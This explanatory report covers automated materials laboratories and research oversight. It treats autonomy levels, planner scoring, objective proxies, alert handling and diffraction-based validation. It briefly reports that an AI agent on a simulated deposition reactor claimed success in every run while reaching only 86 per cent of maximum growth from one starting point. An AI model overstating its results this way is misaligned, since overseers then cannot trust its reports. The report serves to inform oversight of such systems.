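# Automated laboratories in materials science and fusion research: how they work, what they have shown and how to oversee them

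## What an automated laboratory is, and what research oversight consists of

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses at least some of them. People in the field also call it a self-driving or autonomous laboratory. A typical one makes a sample, measures it and uses the measurement to decide what to make next, at any hour and often with nobody in the room. Research oversight means the checks made before, during and after research: funding review, safety approval, licensing, supervision, peer review and correction. Those checks developed around a scientist who stood at a bench and saw what happened, so whoever oversees an automated laboratory has to ask what replaces that scientist's attention.

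### The laboratory Google DeepMind announced for the UK

On 10 December 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced that it would set up its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, for materials research. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory "fully integrated with Gemini", the company's family of AI models. The plan is for robots to make and measure hundreds of materials per day while a team of researchers from several disciplines oversees the work. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the targets would include superconductors, which carry electricity with zero resistance. The company's agreement with the UK government also covers fusion energy and joint research with the UK AI Security Institute,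 the government body that tests AI models for safety.

It is not entirely clear who will direct the robots. Kahn describes Gemini as a kind of scientific brain for the laboratory, while the company says the team of researchers directs the robotics. These descriptions could both be true if people choose the target and Gemini chooses the recipes, but neither text specifies who makes which decisions.

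Google DeepMind's laboratory does not seem to have opened. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of a start, and some headlines that use the word "opens" only repeat the 2025 plan. The latest evidence is a notice for a talk on 24 September 2026 by the materials physicist Artem Mishchenko, published by the Acceleration Consortium, a University of Toronto network for automated research. According to the notice, he "leads the creation of" the laboratory. The University of Manchester's profile page, *Prof. Artem Mischenko*, gives November 2025 as the start of that work. Google DeepMind was therefore probably still setting up the laboratory in autumn 2026, although the notice's description of his role may have been out of date, and the company could have run its first samples without announcing it.

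An undated Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Materials Laboratory Scientist, Thin Films*, gives a better idea of what the laboratory will contain. Thin films are layers of material that machines deposit on a flat wafer. In sputtering, one of the methods listed, ions knock atoms off a block of source material and the atoms settle on the wafer. The composition can vary across the wafer, so a single wafer can hold thousands of compositions for the instruments to screen. A figure like "hundreds of materials per day" could therefore count separately made samples or spots on a wafer. The job also includes leading the structural and chemical validation of these wafers, which suggests that the company expects a human scientist to be responsible for establishing what the films are.

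Google DeepMind already does experimental work through partners. It says that it and the chemistry company Molecule.one invented and confirmed a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days, according to the trade-press article *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*.

### One turn of the loop

The best-known automated laboratory already in operation is the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (June 2026) follows its work through a night, and Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) lists the equipment it started with.

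People set the goal, such as finding a solid that lets ions through more easily and so makes a better battery. A campaign is the series of experiments toward one goal, under one approval.

The planner is the software that proposes the next experiment, and two kinds are common. A statistical planner fits a model to the results so far. For each candidate recipe x, the model predicts a result μ(x) with an uncertainty σ(x), and a widely used rule picks the recipe with the largest μ(x) + κσ(x). A person chooses κ, with larger values favoring recipes whose results are more uncertain and smaller values keeping the search close to recipes that already work. The other kind of planner is a language model, which takes papers and earlier results as text and writes the next procedure in words or code. At the A-Lab, a custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments.

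In 2023 the A-Lab had three robotic arms and eight furnaces in 600 square feet. Synthesis, or making the sample, starts from a stock of about 200 powders. The machines combine powders in small crucibles, turn them into a slurry, spin them with zirconium beads and bake them.

Characterisation means measuring the material the laboratory has made. The main technique is X-ray diffraction, which uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to work out its structure. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ where nλ = 2d sin θ, with n a whole number. A plot of intensity against angle therefore works as a fingerprint of the crystal. For battery materials, the laboratory also measures how well ions move through the sample.

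During analysis, software compares the measured fingerprint with those of known or predicted crystals and estimates which are present and in what amounts. This inference can be wrong; the A-Lab's first claims of new materials led to a published correction. The estimate then goes back to the planner. If no person intervenes between the result and the next experiment, the laboratory runs a closed loop.

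In 2023, Berkeley Lab put its automated laboratory's rate at 100 to 200 samples a day, with decisions made "without human interference". Three years later, Scientific American described people as still setting the direction of inquiry and deciding what to test next. The likeliest explanation is that the system chooses its own experiments within a campaign and people decide what to study between campaigns, a difference the word "autonomous" obscures.

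These steps depend on a layer of software that connects the planner to the hardware. *Self-Building Labs* (October 2026) shows how much of that software a language model can now write. The paper used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a digital model of the laboratory from design files, photographs and manuals, and then to generate the workflows. The hardware in Toronto was a robot arm on a motorised rail, with a gripper, a force sensor and two depth cameras. The planning software checked each movement for collisions, and every command went through the instrument's own programming interface. On a second platform, a small chemistry robot, that interface offered the device's basic actions but no map of where things stood on its deck. The map has to come from another source, and if it is wrong, the robot can carry out a procedure correctly but on the wrong vial.

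### Plain automation, automated laboratories and cloud laboratories

Robots alone do not make an automated laboratory in this sense. Hospitals and drug companies have for decades used machines to pipette, shake and scan, working through lists that people wrote. This is plain laboratory automation. Scientific American reports that Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 tiny wells. Even a laboratory of that size would be plain automation if people wrote its list of experiments.

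A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose customers order experiments remotely. Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, runs one. A scientist submits an experiment and receives a cost estimate, and the machines then do the work. The customer can also be software. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI connected an agent to Ginkgo's machines. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent compared with a published benchmark. Remote ordering matters for oversight because the person who decides an experiment's purpose may never meet the person who has the equipment.

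The idea predates language models. Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King and colleagues in Britain described in 2009, formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce which enzymes and tested them by growing altered strains of yeast. The team then confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that Adam could choose only among growth experiments of this kind, because people had specified the possible actions and measurements in advance. From 2023, systems such as Coscientist and ChemCrow used a language model as the planner and gave it chemistry tools. ChemAgents later carried out six multistep synthesis and characterisation tasks, and a seventh in a new laboratory. By October 2026, language models were filling all the staff roles. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), GPT-6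 was the principal investigator, Claude Fable 5 the experimentalist at the instrument computer, and Claude Opus 5 the manager.

Private investment arrived in the same years. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, launched publicly in September 2025 with $300 million to build AI-run laboratories for the physical sciences. Lila Sciences trains its own reasoning model on data from its own experiments, and its chief autonomous science officer, John Gregoire, compares its open-ended way of working to jazz improvisation. Open-ended work is much harder to approve in advance than a fixed procedure. Governments are also buying automated laboratories. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington State.

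### Why fusion research looks different

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Most projects aim to fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into helium. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Contact with a wall would cool the plasma and damage the wall, so a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, uses magnets to hold the plasma in place.

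One run of a fusion experiment is called a shot. In a tokamak, the operators energise the magnets, let in a little gas, heat it and sustain the resulting plasma, usually for seconds and in the longest cases for many minutes. The machine must then cool and recharge, and operators may complete a few dozen shots on a good day. In laser fusion, the other main approach, a shot is one firing of the lasers at a small capsule of fuel.

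An automated materials laboratory can work quickly because its samples are cheap. It can ruin 50 crucibles in a night and lose very little. Fusion research relies on a small number of large machines, so nobody can run 200 variants side by side. Scientists queue for time on each machine, and a bad plasma pulse can damage equipment that takes months to repair. AI in fusion is therefore mostly software used with existing machines. It predicts when a plasma will become unstable, adjusts the magnets, replaces slow simulations and helps design the next device. The two fields overlap in materials research, since many newer tokamaks need superconducting magnets and all of them need walls that can withstand the plasma.

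The difference also affects oversight. Some plasma instabilities grow within milliseconds, so automatic controllers have long run the shot. The machine's limits require a pause after each shot, during which the control-room team checks the measurements and settles the next one. A closed loop in a materials laboratory has no such pause unless somebody adds one.

### What research oversight consists of

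A doctoral student who makes a new oxide at a university works under most or all of the following stages, probably without thinking of them as one system.

| Stage | What the reviewers examine | What they count on someone at the bench to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Funding review | A proposal: whether the question deserves the money and the applicants can answer it | That the work has drifted from the proposal or reached a dead end |
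| Safety approval | A written procedure with named substances, quantities and equipment | Unexpected heat, smell, colour or pressure; a step that people do differently from the written version |
| Licensing | Whether a laboratory may hold certain materials or run certain equipment | An odd order; a by-product that needs a licence though nobody meant to make it |
| Supervision | Notebooks, plots and a regular conversation | Failed runs, shortcuts and private doubts |
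| Peer review | A manuscript and its data | A contaminated sample, a misaligned instrument, a result that came out once in ten tries |
| Correction | A published claim that others have tried to use or repeat | What was really done that day, and where the sample is now |

Almost nothing in the last column appears on a form. A safety committee does not ask applicants to promise that they will step back if the flask gets hot, because any trained chemist would. This works because one person, or a few people who talk to each other, proposes the experiment, carries it out and judges the result. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of laboratory AI, treats proposing, executing and physically validating an experiment as separate responsibilities, and warns that a successful software run does not by itself confirm a scientific result. When separate systems do these three jobs, information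 that casts doubt on the experiment passes from one system to the others only if someone has built a way to send it.

At night, the problems that get noticed in the A-Lab are those that interrupt the machinery. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the work halts, and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed and looks through the cameras. A powder that has absorbed moisture from the air does not halt the work, though a person weighing it might have seen that it clumped. It goes into the furnace on schedule, comes out as something slightly different, and still yields a readable diffraction pattern.

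Much of what a bench scientist knows is the current state of the laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists some of this as information that software would need: which equipment is occupied, which samples are stable, which supplies remain, and which actions are safe to run at the same time. In the quantum-spin experiments, people assembled the apparatus and wrote the description of what it could do. They also configured and checked a safety agent with preset operating limits, including a maximum voltage and power. Such limits can substitute for a watchful person, but only for hazards that someone identified beforehand.

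Automation affects some stages of oversight more than others. Referees never observed the experiments, so peer review is weaker only in that authors may no longer screen out faulty work before submission, though they might have caught a lot. Licensing is more vulnerable, especially in a cloud laboratory, where the staff who handle a material may not know what the customer wants it for. This is a problem for dual-use research, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Funding review may be missing altogether, because a company spending its investors' money need not submit its research question to a panel of scientists.

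In a conventional laboratory, tired students mislabel vials, forget to write down changed settings and leave out failed runs. A robot's log can hold every command, and *Self-Building Labs* recorded the status of robots and instruments throughout its physical runs. The notice for Mishchenko's talk emphasises capturing negative results, which human scientists seldom publish. An automated laboratory could therefore leave a better record for supervision and correction than a notebook does, at least for everything that has a sensor on it.

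Someone still has to read the records. A supervisor who meets a student once a week might go through a handful of samples. At the rate Berkeley Lab gave in 2023, an automated laboratory would process between 700 and 1,400 samples a week, and reviewing 1,400 at one minute each would take more than 23 hours.

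## Finding out which decisions the machines make

A supervisor who cannot read 1,400 results a week has to choose which ones to read, and a sensible choice depends on knowing where software has taken over from human judgement. The word "autonomous" is not much help. A laboratory might earn it because robots weigh the powders, because software picks the recipes, or because nobody looks at the results until the paper is half written. An overseer will learn more by asking who, or what, made six decisions in a particular campaign:

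- the goal
- the search space, meaning the materials, temperatures and methods open to the planner
- the next experiment
- the stopping point
- the reading of the data, which turns raw measurements into results
- the claim that the laboratory publishes

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) classifies language-model systems in chemistry. It counts a computational loop as closed if the system uses evidence to revise something of scientific consequence, such as a candidate, a plan or a stopping rule, with no human decision in between. This test also works for robots. Plain automation, however long it runs unattended, makes none of the six decisions because it revises nothing.

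### Levels of autonomy

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of autonomy in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap for the field. A tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision. An analyst works within boundaries that people have set. A scientist forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry. Of the six decisions, a tool makes none, an analyst typically chooses experiments and reads data, and a scientist also sets goals. The researchers place most automated laboratories on the lower levels. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case in which an AI agent had carried out the whole process of making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment.

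Other scales have more levels, and they rate the same laboratory differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) borrows its five levels from self-driving cars and puts Berkeley's A-Lab at level four. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at level five, "entirely independent of human supervision". On the zero-to-five scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the A-Lab probably fits best at level three, which is for systems that select and run experiments within a predefined question. *Benchmarking Autonomy* considers its level five an unacceptable operational risk for national facilities that many users share, so an administrator who relied on that rating might exclude a system that people supervise.

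A laboratory's autonomy level also leaves out most of what an overseer worries about. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk. This seems right, because a modestly autonomous laboratory that handles toxic gas needs closer attention than a highly autonomous one that mixes food dyes.

Some systems with "agents" in the headline do not handle physical samples. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes software that runs complex simulations from start to finish. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that a procedure written by a language model does not make a laboratory autonomous. The operators must show that the system can act, respond to feedback, recover from faults and stay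 within constraints.

### Numbers to ask for

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposes measures that are harder to inflate than an autonomy level. One of them, degree of autonomy, depends on where people have to step in. In a piecewise system, a person carries data to the algorithm and instructions back to the equipment. In a semi-closed loop, the algorithm and the equipment communicate directly, but a person still takes some measurements or resets the apparatus. In a closed loop, no one has to step in. A self-motivated system would also choose its own objectives, but Volk and Abolhasani knew of none in 2024.

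The second measure is how long a system runs, with and without human help. One of their own reactors could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, but one ingredient degraded within two days and someone had to make a fresh batch. Its demonstrated running time without help was therefore two days.

Throughput also needs two figures, one for what the equipment could do and one for what it did. The same reactor could take over 1,200 measurements an hour, but took about 100 with the slower reactions that the team studied. The gap is larger for the A-Lab, for which Berkeley Lab gave a figure of 100 to 200 samples a day. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the software that runs the A-Lab, reported about 3,500 samples in a year and a half, or six or seven a day on average. Both figures can be correct, since the average includes repairs and idle weeks. One person can read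 the results from 45 samples a week but not from 1,400, so an overseer should plan for the demonstrated figure and ask how many samples the lab processes at its busiest.

Precision is the spread of results when the laboratory repeats the same recipe. Volk and Abolhasani recommend running other, random recipes between the repeats, because back-to-back repeats can make a machine look more precise than it is. In their simulations, noisier measurements slowed the planner's search for good recipes and made its predictions less certain. They warn that running experiments faster often cannot make up for this noise. They also ask laboratories to report how much hazardous material is in use at one time and how the planner compares with picking recipes at random.

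*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Berkeley system, the A-Lab GPSS, which works inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox because its materials react with moist air. Between 3 November and 26 December 2025 it made 352 lithium metal chlorides. The team was looking for a material with the spinel crystal structure that conducts lithium ions well enough for a solid battery. Two furnaces, each holding six samples for an average of 21 hours, could in theory have processed almost 14 samples a day, but the campaign averaged between six and seven. The software rejected any experiment that duplicated an earlier one, which saved furnace time but left no true repeats among the agents' experiments from which to estimate precision.

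### How a statistical planner chooses

When experiments are slow or expensive, statistical planners usually use Bayesian optimisation. The planner fits a model to past results. This model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the laboratory. For an untried recipe, the surrogate predicts a mean, m, and a spread, s. The most common surrogate, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so s is small near recipes the laboratory has tried and grows with distance from them. A separate formula combines m and s into a score that the planner uses to rank recipes.

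A popular score is expected improvement. Call the best result so far f. If a new recipe gives a result Y, the improvement is Y − f when Y is better than f, and zero otherwise. Averaging that improvement over the bell curve that the surrogate predicts for Y gives

EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − f)/s.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The first term reflects how far the prediction lies above or below the record, and the second increases with the uncertainty of the prediction.

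Suppose the best result so far is 10 and the planner has two candidates.

| Recipe | Mean m | Spread s | z | Chance of beating 10 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% | 0.54 |
| B | 9.5 | 3 | −0.17 | 43% | 0.96 |

Recipe A will probably beat the record, but not by much. Recipe B will probably fall short, but it has a real chance of beating the record by several points, which makes its average improvement larger than A's. The planner therefore picks B, the recipe the surrogate is less certain about. The other common rule, which adds κ times the spread to the mean, also picks B whenever κ is above 0.4.

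This calculation does not include hazard. If B is uncertain because nobody has ever heated that mixture, the uncertainty raises its score, whereas a chemist would probably respond by starting with a tiny amount. Somebody has to include hazard in the objective or add it as a constraint. One standard way is to multiply each score by the estimated probability that the recipe stays within a safety limit. If that probability were 50 per cent for B and 100 per cent for A, B's score would fall to 0.48 and the planner would choose A.

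Real scoring rules contain more human choices than this example does. In the last part of the A-Lab GPSS campaign, the planner generated 5,000 random compositions and scored each one as follows:

score = log(predicted conductivity) + 5 × (predicted spinel fraction, if above 0.9) + spread − number of elements

It then drew up a shortlist of 40 that combined high scores with variety. A composition with a predicted spinel fraction of 0.91 gained 4.55 points from the second term, while one with 0.89 gained nothing. If the logarithm is the natural one, a composition would need a 95-fold rise in conductivity to gain as many points. The team set its own threshold for a successful sample at 0.8. Where the laboratory had made a composition more than once, for instance at different temperatures, the surrogate was trained only on the sample with the highest conductivity, which may have led it to predict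 conductivities that were too high.

These choices steered the search, though there may be good reasons for each. The supplementary notes cover them in about a page. An overseer who asks for the scoring rule, the constraints and the reasons for both can read them in an afternoon.

### What language-model planners add

A language-model planner has no formula of this kind to inspect. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, uses Coscientist, the 2023 system, to explain the common design. The model could issue four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation or run an experiment. A harness, the software that passes text between a model and its tools, carried out each command and added the result to the next prompt. This cycle repeated until the task was finished or the system reached its turn limit. Ferreira da Silva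 and colleagues recount that Coscientist also learned a cloud laboratory's scripting language from its documentation and carried out coupling reactions there.

The systems of 2026 mostly keep this design and differ in how much they let the model do. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, one agent operates a reactor for atomic layer deposition, which builds a thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. The model can call only a small set of functions. On another group's microscope, the model writes Python code and the system runs it directly. An overseer can read a short list of functions in a few minutes, but nobody can list in advance every program a model might write.

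Tests with the Argonne reactor also measured how well models follow instructions and how well they choose a process. Some requests named the process, such as ten cycles of a particular pair of gases, while others named only the material, so the model had to choose the gases. Nine models averaged 0.96 out of 1 for following the instruction and 0.82 for choosing the process. GPT-5 scored 1.0 and 0.93. Newer models have since replaced all nine and would presumably do better. But the nine did worse on processes that seldom appear in the literature, which matters for oversight because laboratories looking for new materials will often use them.

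Language models help mainly by using evidence that does not fit into a score. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) criticise ordinary planners for reducing each measurement to a preset number and leaving the reasons for success unstated. Their system, SynAgent, keeps a written account of how the process works and revises it after each result. It tests conditions it predicts will fail as well as ones it predicts will succeed. In 18 experiments on films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, it found that good crystals grow only between 650 and 690 °C, above an abrupt threshold. A supervisor can challenge a written account like this more easily than a column of scores.

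The Berkeley agents, which used GPT-5, also produced some sensible chemistry. One compound of lithium, manganese and scandium had conducted poorly after heating at 450 °C. An agent inferred from small leftover peaks in the X-ray pattern that the ingredients had not fully reacted, and raised the temperature in steps to 550 °C. A slightly altered recipe then gave the best conductivity of the campaign, 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), about three times the earlier value. The agents also found that adding extra metal improved an iron compound, tried the same with manganese and got a 31-fold increase. Fei and colleagues describe this as an independent rediscovery, but a similar manganese compound was reported in 1984, so the idea may have come from GPT-5's training data.

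Written reasons also have limits as evidence, since they can be fluent and relevant but untestable with the laboratory's equipment. The agents often explained differences in conductivity by how metal atoms were ordered in the crystal, which the laboratory had no instrument to check. About a fifth of the factual claims in the agents' justifications relied on outside literature rather than the laboratory's own data.

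### Why their choices are harder to reproduce

A statistical planner should produce the same shortlist when given the same data, code and random seed. The Berkeley team fixed the seed for its planner. A language model draws each piece of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a different experiment. The result of that experiment then changes every later prompt.

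Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, measured how much an agent's decisions varied between runs on a simulated atomic layer deposition reactor. The agent had to find the shortest gas exposures that still gave close to the maximum growth per cycle, and it decided for itself when to stop. Each test consisted of ten independent runs. With OpenAI's o3 model, on a process that needed long exposures, the chosen exposure to the first gas averaged 3.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second. The agent's search strategy also differed between runs.

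The starting guess, supplied by a person, had an even larger effect. On the same process, the first exposure GPT-5 settled on averaged 2.5 seconds when it started from 0.2 seconds, and 5.5 seconds when it started from 2 seconds. It reached an average of 86 per cent of the maximum growth from the lower start and 99 per cent from the higher one, but reported success in all ten runs from each. An overseer should therefore find out whether software controls the stopping point, and ask for a check on that point that does not come from the agent. Repeating a short campaign from a different starting guess would be an easy way to do this.

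Suppliers can also update or withdraw commercial models. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend treating a model as laboratory equipment, with a recorded version and a formal retirement, so that nobody replaces it unnoticed in the middle of a campaign. Rerunning the exact same version may still not produce the same experiments, so the dependable record is the model's input and output text.

### When the objective is wrong

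A planner of either kind optimizes the number it is given, which is only a proxy for what people want. In the A-Lab GPSS campaign, that number was ionic conductivity. The laboratory pressed each powder into a pellet of thickness L and area A, measured its resistance R and calculated the conductivity as L/(RA). Anything that lowers R therefore raises the score. A better spinel would lower R, but so would a different compound mixed in with the spinel, or a short circuit between the electrodes if the analysis missed it.

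Something like the second case seems to have happened. A compound of lithium with manganese, iron, yttrium and indium reached 0.140 mS/cm, almost three times the team's threshold for a good conductor. X-ray diffraction suggested that only 71 per cent of the sample was spinel. The rest was a lithium indium chloride, a type of material already known to conduct well. The agents had instructions to favour spinels, so they proposed follow-up experiments to remove the impurity, but they never removed it without losing conductivity. The team concluded that the impurity was probably responsible for the high reading.

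If conductivity had been the only objective, nothing would have led the planner to investigate. It would have kept refining the mixture to raise the scores, and the laboratory would have ended up with an expensive way to make a known conductor and no useful spinel. This could happen without an AI agent cheating. The impurity may not fully explain the conductivity, though. A related compound without iron reached 0.119 mS/cm, and the software classified it as pure spinel, but the team later found that the software sometimes missed minor impurities.

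The simulated reactor at Argonne provides a clearer example. In proper atomic layer deposition, growth per cycle levels off once the gas has covered the surface. If some of the second gas remains in the chamber, the film also grows continuously, which adds an amount proportional to the exposure time to each cycle's growth. A planner set to maximise growth per cycle would then choose the longest exposure available. It would score very well, but the process would lose the layer-by-layer control that is the reason for using it.

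Objectives can also leave out requirements that everyone in the field takes for granted. Designers of solid-state batteries usually look for a conductivity of around 1 mS/cm, seven times the Berkeley campaign's best result. That sample contained scandium, which is so expensive that the team limited its use with a separate rule. The score included neither cost nor stability inside a working battery. Overseers can ask the scientists in charge to describe a worthless sample that would get a top score, and to name the measurement that would expose it. If they cannot describe such a sample, they have probably not examined the objective closely.

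### The six decisions in practice

The A-Lab GPSS campaign is unusually well documented, so the decision list can be filled in almost completely.

| Decision | What people did | What software did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chose lithium chloride spinels with high conductivity | Nothing |
| Search space | Chose 21 metal chlorides, a general formula and limits on temperature and scarce stock | Nothing |
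| Next experiment | Designed 77 samples at the start and 12 more along the way | Proposed the other 263 |
| Stopping point | Apparently ended the campaign, after 53 days | Nothing evident |
| Reading of the data | Loaded samples into instruments, corrected 13 conductivity values, rechecked every X-ray pattern afterwards | Identified the crystals and calculated conductivity during the campaign |
| Claim | Wrote the paper and took responsibility for it | Wrote a short conclusion after each experiment, which went into later prompts; helped to polish the paper's wording |

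This was a semi-closed loop by Volk and Abolhasani's definition. Software chose three-quarters of the samples, but people handled every sample between the furnace and the result. They sealed the powders under plastic film, carried them to the X-ray machine, loaded the test cell and measured each pellet with a caliper. The samples therefore still got some of a bench scientist's attention, at the stage when a discoloured or clumped powder would be easiest to see. A fully automatic campaign would be faster but would lose that attention.

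The row on reading the data deserves the most scrutiny. Of the 13 conductivity values that people corrected, the software had set six to a very low default because it detected no clear signal, though most of those samples had a weak one. The other seven came from fits that made no physical sense but passed the software's test for bad fits. Any experiments that the agents proposed before the corrections relied on the wrong numbers. The short conclusions in the last row could spread errors in the same way, because they are scientific claims that shape later experiments and a person may not have approved them.

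Which decisions the machines make depends on the campaign and can change from one customer to the next. In February 2026 Ginkgo invited people from a conference to suggest experiments by typing plain-language commands, and dozens of experiments were running by the afternoon, according to Scientific American. People chose those experiments, and software worked out how to carry them out. In OpenAI's protein project on Ginkgo's machines, people chose the target and the agent helped choose the experiments. A single approval for "the Ginkgo laboratory" would have covered both projects, even though they divided the decisions between people and machines differently.

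It can be hard to tell from a laboratory's queue whether a person or an AI system chose an experiment. AlabOS accepts recipes from both in the same format and does not distinguish between them. The A-Lab GPSS team dealt with this by labelling each sample with the person or agent that proposed it. Any laboratory could do the same, and an overseer should insist on it.

### Who answers the alerts at night

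The 2024 account of AlabOS suggests that the e-mails and Slack messages Berkeley's graduate students receive at night are closer to maintenance calls than to human supervision. Each alert contains a message and a list of options. Someone has to choose an option, do any work it requires and confirm, and the program then continues accordingly. Examples include a robot arm failing to pick up a sample and a rise in the surrounding temperature. The designers wanted people to be able to respond without knowing much about the laboratory, so that developers and ordinary users could share the job.

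The same paper reports errors in about 5 per cent of the tasks that involved loading and running the box furnaces, a similar share of X-ray diffraction tasks, and 6 of the 27 tasks that used furnaces with a controlled gas supply. The percentages for all types of task imply about 280 tasks with errors. If these were spread evenly over the year and a half, the A-Lab had an error about every two days, although software may have resolved some of them by trying again. In 84 cases the whole task failed, and a person had to deal with the affected samples and reset the equipment.

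A student who is alerted at three in the morning to clear a jam is not reviewing the science or being asked to. The newer system has one scientific trigger, which flags conductivity measurements that fit the standard model badly, but that test let seven bad fits through. An overseer can ask for the list of conditions that send an alert and check whether any concern the result instead of the machinery. The overseer can also ask who may cancel an experiment. The AlabOS dashboard has a button for it, and when someone presses it during a running task, the software determines how to halt without abruptly interrupting the robots. The log will not show whether a graduate student who dislikes the look of a result feels entitled to press the button.

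## Checking a claimed new material

An automated laboratory's log can show that the robot weighed the right powders and that the furnace reached the right temperature. Checking that the machines followed the procedure is called verification. Validation means checking whether the result is true of the physical world. For a new material, this involves five questions, best asked in this order because a wrong answer to an early one can make the rest pointless.

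1. Did the laboratory make the compound it meant to make? The data should fit that compound better than they fit known compounds, leftover ingredients or a mixture of these.
2. Is the sample pure? Measurements of composition or conductivity average over everything in the crucible, so they describe the compound only if there is little else in there.
3. What is its structure, down to which element sits where in the crystal?
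4. Is it new to science? The answer depends on what "new" means and on how thoroughly somebody has searched the literature.
5. Is it useful? Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project, a database of computed materials at Berkeley Lab, says that a material needs the right properties and also has to work in devices, scale up and cost little enough.

### How software reads a diffraction pattern

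An X-ray diffraction pattern is a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal, and their heights depend on which atoms the cell contains and where they are. In a powder, the peaks of different compounds often overlap, so matching them one by one is unreliable.

Rietveld refinement fits the whole pattern at once. The software starts from a list of candidate crystals and calculates the pattern that each would produce. It adds these patterns together in trial proportions, on top of a smooth background. Then it adjusts the proportions, cell dimensions, peak widths and sometimes the atoms' positions until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. The best-fitting proportions become the reported purity. The usual score for the fit is

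R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise measurements. A perfect fit would score zero.

*Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (Shin, Bridges and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 15 per cent as a typical score for laboratory instruments. It also explains that a fit can score well while visibly disagreeing with the data, and that a physically correct model can score worse than a rival, especially if the data are noisy or the sample contains impurities. Expert crystallographers therefore look at the plotted curves before they accept a fit.

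The list of candidates matters at least as much as the score. If the true compound is missing from the list, the software will fit the data as closely as it can with the others. The analysis can also miss glassy material, which produces no sharp peaks. The proportions usually cover only the crystalline part of the sample, so a powder that is half glass can appear 100 per cent pure.

### Why ordered and disordered versions look alike

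In an ordered compound, each element has its own sites in the crystal, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same kind of site at random. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a solid solution, a single crystal in which sodium and potassium are scattered over the same sites in any proportion. Compounds predicted by computation are nearly always ordered, because the standard calculation needs a definite atom at every site.

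Suppose layers of element A alternate with layers of element B. At certain angles, the waves from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step. If every layer contains the same random mixture of A and B, the waves cancel and there is no peak. If the layers are ordered, the cancellation is incomplete and a small extra peak appears. Electrons scatter the X-rays, so the height of this peak depends on how much the two elements differ in their number of electrons, Z. For a crystal with equal amounts of A and B and nothing else, the extra peak is roughly

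[(Z_A − Z_B) / (Z_A + Z_B)]²

times as strong as a main peak. The table applies this formula to pairs of elements from compounds discussed below. The percentages are only a guide, since the real crystals contain other atoms too.

| Elements to tell apart | Electrons | Strength of the extra peak | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 16% | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nickel and antimony | 28 and 51 | 8% | Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ |
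| Chromium and iron | 24 and 26 | 0.2% | Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| Iron and cobalt | 26 and 27 | 0.04% | Al₄FeCo₃ |
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 0.01% | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |

A routine measurement would show the first two peaks and miss the last two. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) had this problem with two compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They calculated that the extra peaks would be at most 0.04 per cent as strong as the strongest one, and the ordered and disordered models fitted their data equally well.

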